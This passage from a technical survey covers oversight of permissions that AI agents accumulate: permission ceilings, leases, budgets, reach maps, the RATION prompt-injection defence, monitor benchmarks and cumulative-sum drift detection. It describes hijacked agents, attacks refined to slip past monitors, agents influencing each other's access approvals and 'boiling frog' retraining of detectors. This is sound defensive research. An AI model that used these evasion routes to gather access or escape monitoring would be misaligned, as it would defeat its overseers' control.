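- **s** depends on how close the session is to a forbidden combination. If the session already has a share φ of the combination, s is 1/(1 − φ). Under the Rule of Two, one property out of three makes s equal to 1.5, and two make it 3. The issuer refuses the third at any price.

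Splitting a request doesn't lower the price, because the price depends on what the agent holds, not how it asked. Two write permissions and one read permission weigh 7 whether the agent obtained them in one request or three. If the last of them brings the session closer to a forbidden combination, s rises, and so does the price of everything the agent already holds. The surcharge raises the price slightly when the agent makes three requests instead of one. Under the rule that approved any increase of up to 5%, an agent could get a large increase approved by splitting it into small ones.

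Parkinson and colleagues illustrate the prices with an agent that has to repair a failing build in a public repository. Its baseline permissions let it read public issues, so the session has already handled untrusted input and s is 1.5. The agent first asks only to read the code. After six minutes it finds the fault and asks for write access, which raises s to 3 because write access to a public repository counts as an outside channel. It finishes six minutes later and gives both permissions back.

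| Plan | Permissions held | Minutes | Cost per minute | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read first, then write | Read | 6 | 1.5 | 9 |
| | Read and write | 6 | 14 | 84 |
| | | | **Total** | **93** |
| Request both at the start | Read and write | 20 | 12 | **240** |

The second plan costs 12 a minute, or 3 × (1 + 3). The first costs slightly more once it includes write access, because the agent pays a surcharge on its second request.

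The example exaggerates the benefit of reading first, because the second plan also keeps its permissions for 20 minutes. If that agent had finished in 12 minutes and given them back, it would have paid 144 units. Of the 147 units the first plan saves, 96 come from returning the permissions early and only 51 from waiting to request write access. Parkinson and colleagues present the numbers as an illustration rather than a result, with settings chosen to make the system's behaviour visible. They say it is an open question whether agents will respond to the prices. The experiment in which cost labels reduced over-privileged tool choices suggests that some will.

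In their simulated attack, the budget limited how much private code the hijacked agent could see, and the ceiling kept it from publishing any. As the agent requested access to one private repository after another, the charge against its budget climbed from 3.5 to 49.3 units a minute. It got access to eight repositories before the remaining budget was too small to add another. About 18 minutes after its first request, the budget ran out and the agent lost access to all eight.

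The five-grant agent would have reached the ceiling in week 6. Suppose the company had then given the remaining work to a second agent that never read the tracker, and that this agent's ceiling allowed the other four permissions. If the build settings and the deployment credential count as writing and the alert rules as administering, those permissions weigh 1 + 3 + 3 + 9 = 16 and use 48 units a minute before any surcharge. The budget in the illustration holds 600 units and gains five a minute, so the agent could have all four permissions for about 14 minutes at a stretch and about two and a half hours a day. This is far better than permanent access, but still long enough for the agent to release a faulty version and switch off the alarm.

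The guarantees depend on four assumptions:

1. Everything the agent can do passes through the issuer.
2. The baseline does not itself break the ceiling.
3. Every permission carries the right properties.
4. Credentials expire with their leases, and the issuer can revoke them quickly.

Parkinson and colleagues consider the first the most demanding. The build machine, for example, already has its own credentials, which the issuer never granted. When the agent uses the build settings to run a command there, its access to the settings counts toward the agent's limit, but what the machine can reach does not.

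The baseline is another weak point. If an agent keeps leasing the same permission, the system proposes that the owner add it to the baseline, where it no longer uses the agent's budget. This is sensible, because otherwise the agent would spend its budget on ordinary work. But Parkinson and colleagues warn that "individually reasonable additions can accumulate into over-entitlement". The owner could have added every grant in the example this way, since the agent used them constantly and each proposal would have come with a record of real need. The ceiling would still block the combinations on its list, and the company could keep a separate rule about what an agent may hold permanently. Any other permission added to the baseline would stop using the budget and would no longer affect the price of the next request. An owner who also compared each proposal with the original baseline would at least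 see how much the agent's permissions had grown.

### A budget shared by many agents

A budget can also cover many agents at once. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026) applies such a budget to actions instead of permissions. Each action uses up an amount equal to a cautious estimate of the loss that would remain after every attempt to undo it.

Mohammadi simulated 50 purchasing agents, each able to place orders of up to $50,000, in a company that could tolerate $250,000 of losses from these orders in a trading day. A supplier's price alert gave all the agents a reason to buy at once. With only individual limits, the company exceeded its tolerance in all 300 runs, by an average factor of 2.4. With a thousand agents, the factor was 48. When the agents shared a budget, the company stayed within its tolerance every time. An attacker who split a $1.5 million transfer into small payments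 got all of it past the individual limits but only $459,000 past the shared budget.

The budget let through only 14% of the sudden rush of orders, and later ordinary orders had to wait for it to refill. It also depended on accurate prices. When the attacker's payments were falsely labeled as refundable, losses exceeded the tolerance in 77% of runs. When every price was half what it should have been, losses exceeded it in 32%. People notice and correct prices that are too high because legitimate orders get blocked, but nothing alerts them to prices that are too low.

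This kind of budget limits the damage an agent can do with permissions it already has, so it would help even if nobody ever removed any of them. It suits purchases better than the actions in the five-grant example, because the company could estimate what it would lose on an unwanted order but would have trouble doing so for a faulty release or a silenced alarm.

### Maps of what an agent can reach

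A reach map is a diagram of accounts, agents and resources, with an arrow wherever one can influence another. Reviewers can use it to judge a new grant by what the grant newly puts within reach. Security teams already use maps like this for ordinary cloud accounts. Attack-path tools search a company's access settings for routes from something exposed to the internet to something valuable, so that defenders can block those routes.

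Suppose three parties can write to the software company's issue tracker: strangers, a support agent that copies in customers' emails, and a sales agent that files feature requests. The coding agent reads the tracker. The build machine has credentials for the live servers, the store of finished software, the customer database and the account that opens new cloud machines. Until week 6, no arrow connects these two halves of the map.

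| Grant | Permissions added | New routes from the three parties to the four systems |
|---|---|---|
| Week 3: read the private code | 1 | 0 |
| Week 6: write to the build settings | 1 | 12 |
| Week 10: use the deployment credential | 1 | 0 |
| Week 13: edit the alert rules | 1 | 0 |

The grant in week 6 adds one arrow to the map, from the coding agent to the build settings, and this gives each of the three parties a route to each of the four systems. On a list of permissions, the grant looks like the others. The map can also help the company find a safe way to approve the request. If the company gave this agent a separate build machine without those four credentials, none of the 12 routes would exist.

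The zeros show two weaknesses. The deployment credential opens nothing new in week 10 because the build machine could already reach the live servers. A reviewer who looks only at newly reachable systems would approve it, and the more an agent can reach, the more harmless each further grant appears. The map therefore needs a fixed starting point. The grant in week 13 scores zero because nobody put the alert system on the list of things to protect. If the system were listed, the grant would open three routes, one from each party.

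Parisel offers a formal version called least autonomy. It arranges a company's resources in a tree, like folders on a computer, and measures the distance between two permissions by the lowest folder that contains both resources. Two resources that share only the top folder are 1/2 apart, and each further level they share divides the distance by four. Sensitive resources can raise the result by a factor of up to two. A company satisfies least autonomy if it meets three conditions:

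- The permissions an agent holds, or can reach through other agents, are never further apart than a set limit.
- The company has explicitly authorised every link through which one agent can influence another.
- No two agents form a dangerous pattern, such as one agent that can influence another's decision about its own access.

In Parisel's example of the last condition, one agent writes evidence into a review queue, and a second reads the queue and decides whether the first can access a restricted release. Both agents stay well within the distance limit, and a review of either one's permissions would probably find nothing wrong. But their combined permissions let the first agent influence the decision on its own request. This counts as collusion in the model, even if neither agent intends it. An agent that writes its own permission requests for an automated reviewer could be in much the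 same position.

Parisel's procedure repeats the calculation whenever permissions, resources or approval rules change. For 100 agents with 50 permissions each, the calculation compares at most about 25 million pairs of permissions, which a computer can do quickly.

The five-grant agent would probably stay within the framework's limit. In Parisel's example company, Engineering is two levels below the top of the tree, so any two resources inside it are at most 0.0625 apart, and the example's limit is 0.5. The tracker, the code, the build settings, the live servers and the alert rules could all belong to Engineering. The measure also ignores what an agent can do to a resource, so permission to read a file counts the same as permission to delete it. The map links agents to each other, so the build machine and its credentials would appear only if somebody entered the machine as an agent. Parisel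 lists the missing measure of severity as a limitation and leaves tests of the framework's accuracy to future work.

The older attack graphs that Parisel cites as forerunners require more evidence for each arrow, which must specify the conditions an attacker needs to take that step. These graphs raise fewer false alarms but take more work to maintain. Parisel's arrows show only that influence is possible, so in a company where most agents can exchange messages, the map may connect nearly everything and give reviewers little help in choosing between requests.

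### How the designs compare

| Design | What it covers | Cost to legitimate work | Reliance on correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceilings | Combinations that somebody has listed | Refuses harmless tasks that happen to match a forbidden combination | High |
| Leases and task-scoped credentials | Any permission, but not what the agent did or learned with it | Renewals, and tasks that lack something they need | Low for leases; high for task-scoped credentials |
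| Budgets | The total held or spent, whatever it consists of | Delays after heavy use | High, because the labels set the prices |
| Reach maps | Indirect access through tools and other agents | False alarms where everything is connected | High, and the map must be complete |

A lease is the best default for permissions that nobody has classified, because it requires only an expiry time. Only a ceiling is enough for a combination of permissions that would be intolerable even for a minute, because a budget would allow the combination briefly and a lease would allow it until the lease expired. The ceiling also needs a reach map, or it will miss a combination that an agent assembles through a build machine.

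Label errors are most dangerous when they make something look safe. If someone marks a tool as having no outside channel when it has one, the ceiling will allow the combination it exists to stop, and no error message will appear. A label that is too strict blocks someone's work, so the company hears about it the same day. Because staff report only the mistakes that get in their way, corrections will make labels looser over time if nothing else is done. A company could counter this by checking a random sample of the labels nobody complains about.

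The limits themselves can also grow in small steps. Each design has a setting that somebody can relax, such as the boundary, the length of a lease, the size of the budget or the distance at which a map raises an alarm. Each time a limit blocks useful work, its owner has a good reason to relax it slightly. In Mohammadi's simulation, a budget of twice the company's tolerance led to excessive losses in up to 33% of runs, compared with none when the two were equal. A few small increases could bring a budget to that level. Reviewers should therefore examine a request to raise a limit at least as closely as a request for a permission, and compare the proposed limit with the original.

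## How to test oversight of accumulated permissions

Before an agent does damage, a company that adopts ceilings, leases or budgets needs to know whether they work. Researchers have tested monitors that keep a running record of what an agent does, but almost always within a single task. Permissions that build up over months require different tests, some of which statisticians and network engineers have already developed.

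### Monitors that keep a running total

*RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, October 2026) limits what an agent does over a whole task as well as in each step. It mainly aims to prevent harm from prompt injection. In one example, a planted log entry leads an agent to restart a service repeatedly. The agent has permission for every restart, but together the restarts keep the service offline.

Before a task starts, RATION uses a language model to extract explicit limits from the user's request, such as the only address the agent may email or the number of emails it may send. RATION also limits the number of tool calls, the number of calls that change something or contact an outside party, and the amount of text the model processes. It sets each of these limits at the 95th percentile of past harmless runs of similar tasks, so about one harmless run in twenty would exceed it. An ordinary program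 checks every call and blocks those that break an explicit limit. If a call would exceed one of the limits based on past runs, the program only holds it and prompts the agent to reconsider.

On DTap, the hardest of four benchmarks, attackers achieved their goal in 38.7% of runs without a defence and 16.5% with RATION. On the other three, RATION cut the attackers' success rate to 1.4% or less, and agents completed nearly as many harmless tasks as without it.

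The running totals accounted for only part of RATION's reduction in attack success. The researchers switched on its controls one after another. In DTap's telecom tasks, attack success fell by 35.9 percentage points, 2.5 of them due to the totals. In another benchmark, AgentDyn, it fell by 52.3 points, 17.8 of them due to the totals. The rest came from checks on single calls, such as whether the agent was emailing the person the user had named. These shares might have differed if the researchers had added the controls in another order.

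RATION's counts reset to zero at the start of each task. Each time a count reaches its limit and the program intervenes, it raises that limit by half so that it doesn't keep interrupting the agent. After five interventions, a limit of 10 calls becomes about 76 (10 × 1.5⁵). This is reasonable for a task that turns out to be longer than usual, but applied to permissions over several months, the same rule would raise the limit whenever the agent reached it.

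Du and colleagues also tested attacks refined to get past RATION. On the telecom tasks, the original attacks succeeded in 6.4% of runs, and versions refined by a search program succeeded in 15.7%. Most of the successful ones exploited tool descriptions, which RATION trusts. Tests of permission oversight should likewise include sequences of requests written by someone who knows how the oversight works.

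### Stopping at the right moment

*PASTABench* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can stop an agent while a danger is still building up. Its 1,139 synthetic sequences are based on cooking, laboratory work and digital tools. Each begins normally, then shows a first sign of danger, and later reaches an action that would do irreversible harm. In one sequence, a warning appears that certain files are critical, and the agent later skips the confirmation step and deletes them in bulk. After every turn, the model acting as monitor reads the history so far and decides whether to let the agent continue. The monitor should step in after the first sign of danger and before the harmful action.

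The 16 models stopped the agent too early in 46.6% of sequences on average, and too late in 0.4%. The best model, GPT-4o, made a "perfect" interruption in 40.7%. A perfect interruption must also name the specific type of hazard, so this score understates how well GPT-4o timed its interruptions. By the benchmark's count, it was neither early nor late in 68.2% of sequences. GPT-4o had also drafted the labels that defined the right moment to interrupt, which may have helped its score. Much newer models are now available.

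The low rate of late stops is not very reassuring, because every sequence contained a danger. A monitor that stopped every agent on the first turn would never be late. To measure the full downside of such caution, the benchmark would need sequences that stay harmless to the end.

Sun and colleagues also replaced alarming words such as "knife" and "transfer" with neutral ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro then stopped at the right time in 115 sequences where it had previously stopped too early. QwQ-32B, which had made almost as many early stops, improved in only 27. The researchers conclude that the weaker models react more to vocabulary than to the situation. A request to edit alert rules sounds harmless whether or not the agent can also deploy code, so a fair test of permission oversight would use the same plain wording for dangerous and harmless requests.

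### From one task to many months

Results from tests within a single task are a better guide to how software will track permissions over months than to how people will. A program that correctly adds up 20 steps can also add up 20 months of grants if someone keeps the records. But human reviewers may forget grants made months earlier, or may never have seen them.

Short tests can also prevent the buildup of permissions they are meant to study. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, points out that privilege drift disappears in agents that work in separate episodes "only because permissions reset between tasks".

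*When Consent Outlives Context* (2026) describes a test of how permissions saved during some tasks carry over to others. The researchers took harmless tasks from Terminal-Bench, a collection of command-line jobs, and accumulated the approvals that each coding agent would have saved while doing them. They then took actions from other tasks that would have required approval in a fresh installation and measured what share went through without a prompt. In Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, the share was 12% after one task, 44% after two and 84% after 64. In Goose, another agent, it was 100% after one task.

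This is the most direct measurement so far of how approvals accumulate across tasks. It shows how quickly users lose the chance to refuse an action, but not how quickly the danger grows or how often real users save their approvals.

Months of grants also provide far fewer examples. *ToolChain-CRC* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) shows how to use an agent's past runs to set an alarm threshold with a statistical guarantee. Each complete run counts as one example, however many steps it has. As a precaution, the method adds one imaginary failure to the record. A company that wants undetected failures in at most 5% of runs therefore needs at least 19 past runs, even if none of them failed, because the imaginary failure then makes 1 in 20. An agent can finish 19 short tasks in a morning, but if each run is a year of grants, the company has to follow 19 agents for a year.

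The basic guarantee also requires future runs to resemble past ones, which is a strong assumption over a year in which the models, tools and agents' jobs may all change. A second version of the method gives more weight to the past runs that most resemble the current one and reports how many useful examples that leaves.

### Detecting slow growth

A company can also check whether an agent's permissions are growing, without waiting for a particular combination to appear. Suppose a program scores the permissions each week and records the change. At first, grants and removals roughly cancel out, so the weekly change averages zero, with a standard deviation of 2 units. Then removals fall behind grants, and the score starts to rise by an average of 1 unit a week.

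The simplest alarm goes off when the score rises by more than 6 units in one week, which is three standard deviations above the normal average. If the changes follow a bell curve, an ordinary week has a 0.135% chance of setting off the alarm, or one false alarm every 741 weeks on average. Once the drift begins, the chance rises only to 0.62%, so the alarm takes 161 weeks on average to go off. By then the agent has gained about 161 units.

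A cumulative-sum test, often called CUSUM, adds up small increases that a single-week alarm would ignore. Every week, the program adds the latest change to a running sum and subtracts a fixed allowance, here 0.5. If the result is negative, it resets the sum to zero. The alarm goes off when the sum reaches a limit, here 16:

new sum = the larger of 0 and (old sum + this week's change − 0.5)

For example, changes of +2, −1 and +3 take the sum from zero to 1.5, back to 0 and then to 2.5. Before the drift begins, the allowance keeps pulling the sum down towards zero. Afterwards, the sum rises by an average of half a unit a week, which suggests it will reach 16 in about 32 weeks. The true average time is a little shorter because the sum cannot go below zero.

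A standard approximation by the statistician David Siegmund gives the average number of weeks until an alarm:

(e^(−2db) + 2db − 1) / (2d²)

Here *d* is the average weekly change minus the allowance, divided by the standard deviation, and *b* is the limit divided by the standard deviation, plus a correction of 1.166. In this example *b* is 16/2 + 1.166 = 9.166. After the drift begins, *d* is (1 − 0.5)/2 = 0.25, which gives 28.7 weeks until an alarm. Before it begins, *d* is −0.25, which gives 738 weeks between false alarms.

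| Alarm | Average time between false alarms | Average time to detect the drift |
|---|---|---|
| Rise of more than 6 units in one week | 741 weeks | 161 weeks |
| Cumulative sum with allowance 0.5 and limit 16 | 738 weeks | 29 weeks |

The cumulative sum finds the drift more than five times as fast, with almost the same rate of false alarms. The statistics software company SAS describes choosing the allowance and the limit this way, from the average times the user wants. An allowance of half the expected drift is also the best choice in theory. *Telemetry and Concealment in Self-Adapting Generative AI* (2026) proposes a cumulative sum as a trigger for reviewing AI systems that change during use. It cites a classical result that no other test with the same false-alarm rate has a shorter worst-case delay, provided false alarms are rare and the test's designer knows how the data behave before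 and after the change.

That condition will rarely hold for permissions. An agent may gain no permissions for two months, then several in a row when a project starts. *The Boiling Frog Threshold* (2026) reports a false-alarm rate above 95% for cumulative sums applied to a signal whose ordinary noise kept changing. Settings that work for one system may also not work for another. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that a cumulative-sum rule developed on one model and used unchanged on two others caught 6 of 18 drifting conversations on one and 1 of 18 on the other. A company would have to choose its settings using its own records, then test them on records it had set aside.

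A company would also have to plan for the number of agents it runs. One false alarm in 738 weeks is about one every 14 years for a single agent, but a company with 1,000 agents would get one or two a week.

Even a well-tuned alarm could miss the danger in the five-grant example. With the weights that Parkinson and colleagues suggest, the five grants add 1, 1, 3, 3 and 9 units. The cumulative sum reaches only 11 in week 13, which is too low to trigger its alarm. The alert rules do trigger the single-week alarm that week, but this is seven weeks after the grant that broke the Rule of Two. A growth alarm can prompt someone to examine an agent that steadily collects permissions, but it can't replace a ceiling.

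### When the baseline learns the drift

Agents' jobs change, so a company may want its detector to keep updating its baseline, but gradual drift can then come to count as normal. Suppose the program above compares each week's change with the average of the previous 12 weeks instead of with zero. When the score starts to rise by 1 unit a week, that average rises too, reaching 1 after 12 weeks. Ignoring random variation, the drift never lifts the cumulative sum above 1.75, far below the limit of 16, so the agent can keep gaining a unit a week without being flagged.

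Security researchers call the deliberate version of this a "boiling frog" attack. In *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008) studied a detector that learned normal traffic patterns on an internet backbone. Their attacker added junk traffic before flooding part of the network, so that the detector would learn to treat large fluctuations as normal. The detector missed 4% of floods when trained on clean data, and 24% after a week in which junk raised traffic on the affected links by 10%. When the attacker instead raised traffic by 5% a week for three weeks, the chance of evading detection was 50%. A later paper, *Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors*, found that such gradual attacks needed much less junk traffic and only moderately more time. Engineers who approve one useful grant after another could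 unintentionally retrain a detector in the same way.

The problem can also arise without an attacker. *Lightweight Change Detection for Adaptive Collective Perception in Dynamic Environments* (2026) tested a cumulative sum whose reference value was continually updated with new measurements. After a real change, the reference moved towards the new value and the sum stopped growing.

Fernandez (2026), in *From Admission to Invariants*, compared fixed and moving baselines in a simulated agent. Over 250 steps, the share of the agent's actions that used safe tools fell from 75% to 15%. A detector's score against the moving baseline, the agent's recent history, peaked at 0.388, then fell to 0.270 as that history filled with the new behaviour. A score against the fixed baseline, a snapshot from the start, rose to 0.217 and kept rising in a longer test.

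This shows that a moving baseline can stop detecting a change, but not that it takes longer to detect one. The fixed baseline took 206 steps to reach its alarm level. Fernandez didn't set an alarm level for the moving one, which might have triggered an alarm sooner. The simulation also included hard rules, which never detected anything because they banned only tools the agent didn't have.

Letting a monitor's baseline update can be reasonable. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) cites a study in which such monitors detected four types of anomaly faster than fixed thresholds did. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (2010) found that an unconstrained attacker could mislead one such detector, but that the right constraints could make this arbitrarily difficult. For permissions, a natural constraint is to require a person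 to approve each change to the baseline.

A company could use two detectors, one with a moving baseline to catch sudden changes and one with a fixed baseline to track the total. A simple test would be to feed them an invented history in which an agent's permissions grow by the same small amount every week. If a detector hasn't raised an alarm by the time the total has doubled, it is treating the gradual growth as normal.

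### A direct experiment

None of these methods shows whether people notice permissions accumulating to a dangerous level. Nobody has yet run the experiment proposed below.

Reviewers would decide on permission requests from several agents at a simulated company. Each agent would make ten requests over three simulated months, and half the agents would end up with a forbidden combination of permissions if the reviewer approved everything. Researchers would randomly assign each reviewer to one of four conditions.

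| Condition | What the reviewer sees | What the condition tests |
|---|---|---|
| Request alone | The new permission and the reason for it | Ordinary per-change review |
| Current holdings | The request and a list of the agent's permissions | Whether people can spot a combination in a list |
| Newly reachable actions | The request and what the agent could do afterwards that it can't do now | Whether it helps to work out the consequences for them |
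| Enforced ceiling | The request alone, while a program refuses any grant that completes a listed combination | What a written list catches and what it misses |

Each dangerous sequence would be paired with a harmless one that differs only in an earlier grant, so the final request would have the same wording and reasons in both. For example, an agent might receive a deployment credential in its seventh request and ask to edit alert rules in its tenth. In the harmless sequence, the seventh request would be for access to a style guide. Reviewers who see only the current request should refuse the tenth equally often in both sequences. If they don't, they are either remembering earlier requests or picking up clues the researchers accidentally left. To make remembering harder, as it would be over three real months, the researchers would mix the agents' requests together and spread them over several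 sittings.

The researchers would also need evidence that the combinations are unacceptable. Before the experiment, a separate panel would judge each agent's full set of permissions as a single request. The researchers would keep only the dangerous sets that most of the panel refused and the harmless sets that most of the panel approved. The people who write the ceiling's list should not see the test sequences, or the program would stop them all by design.

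The experiment would measure four outcomes:

- **Dangerous sequences stopped in time**, meaning that the agent never held the forbidden combination.
- **The greatest reach attained**, since an agent might get access to a lot before anyone stops it.
- **Legitimate grants refused**, both to harmless agents and to dangerous ones before their last step.
- **Reviewer time**, for each decision and in total.

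The first outcome means little without the third. If a forbidden combination consists of three permissions, a reviewer who refused 10% of all requests at random would stop 27% of the dangerous sequences (1 − 0.9³) without understanding any of them.

Researchers would need about 93 dangerous sequences per condition to tell a stop rate of 50% from one of 30%, assuming the usual 5% chance of finding a difference that isn't there and 80% chance of finding one that is. Adding the harmless twins makes 186 sequences per condition and 744 in all. A smaller difference, such as 50% versus 40%, would require about 390 dangerous sequences per condition.

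The figure of 93 is also based on independent sequences, but decisions by the same reviewer tend to be correlated because some reviewers are stricter than others. If each reviewer judged four dangerous sequences and four harmless ones, and this correlation were 0.1, the requirement would rise by 30% to about 121. That would take 31 reviewers per condition, or 124 in total. Each would make 80 decisions, which would take between about 22 and 52 minutes at the speeds that Hossain and colleagues measured for simple and detailed screens.

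Only 4 of those 80 requests (5%) would complete a forbidden combination, compared with half in the study by Hossain and colleagues. That rate is probably still far higher than in real work, so reviewers would be more alert than usual. Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers came closer to real conditions by planting a single dangerous command in each session.

If reviewers who saw an agent's current permissions did no better than those who saw only the request, listing those permissions would not be enough, and companies would need to show reviewers the consequences of approval or enforce a ceiling on permissions. If people in all three review conditions stopped most of the dangerous sequences, that would be good evidence against the worry about per-change review. The same materials could also test automated reviewers, which can judge thousands of sequences at little cost.

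An agent following a fixed script can't respond to a refusal, whereas a real agent might ask for a different permission that has the same effect. A second version of the test could use live agents, including some told to obtain a forbidden combination of permissions through any sequence of requests that looks reasonable. In both versions, the reviewer should see information from the company's own records. Parkinson and colleagues make the same point about requests for extra access, because an agent under an attacker's control would write a misleading explanation.

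### Replaying real grants

A company can test a new rule on its own records by taking a year or two of permissions granted to and removed from its agents and applying the rule to each entry in order. This replay shows when each agent first held a forbidden combination, how its total permissions grew, and which grants the rule would have refused. Engineers can then judge which of those refusals would have stopped useful work.

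Parkinson and colleagues, who proposed elastic least privilege, suggest using replay to set how often an agent must borrow a permission before the system proposes making it permanent. A low threshold lets permissions accumulate, while a high one causes more interruptions. They also suggest replaying recorded tasks, both harmless and hostile, to choose how much to deduct from an agent's budget, so that ordinary work is rarely interrupted but a hijacked agent quickly runs out.

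Replay could also separate excess permissions that an agent still holds after using them for the last time from those it never needed. The snapshots of cloud accounts mixed the two together. *CreepScope* (2026) makes this distinction and proposes a measure for the first kind.

A log shows what happened under the old rule, but not what an agent's owner would have requested after a refusal under the new one. Replay is therefore most reliable up to each agent's first refusal. An agent may also have had more access than it needed before the log began, so the baseline should come from a written description of the agent's job, not from its permissions in the first month.

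### Trying every sequence

A model checker is a program that explores every state a system can reach, so unlike replay, it also covers sequences that never occurred. Parkinson and colleagues suggest running one against the program that issues permissions, with an imaginary agent that may make any requests in any order. The checker either confirms that no sequence up to a chosen number of steps breaks the rules or produces the shortest one that does.

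This is possible even though no algorithm can answer the safety question for every system, because the checker works on a model with a fixed set of permissions and a limited number of steps. It also doesn't have to treat every order of requests separately. An agent could receive five of 20 permissions in 1,860,480 orders, but these produce only 15,504 different sets. If the rules also depend on what the agent held in the past, each permission has three possible states (never held, held now, or held before), so 20 permissions have about 3.5 billion combined states (3²⁰). Checkers can often reduce this number by grouping similar states. Budgets that refill continuously are harder to check because the checker has to divide time into steps, and Parkinson and colleagues note that someone must then put a limit on the resulting error.

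A sequence of requests that breaks the rules is useful even if nobody would make those requests, because it shows engineers what to fix. The checker could also help a company decide how large an agent's budget should be, by searching for the requests that let the agent see the most private data before the budget runs out.

The checker's results apply only to the model. If the model of the software company leaves out the build machine's credentials, the checker will miss everything the coding agent can reach through them. Somebody therefore has to test the model against the real system, for instance by giving a test agent the same permissions and having it try to reach things that are unreachable in the model.
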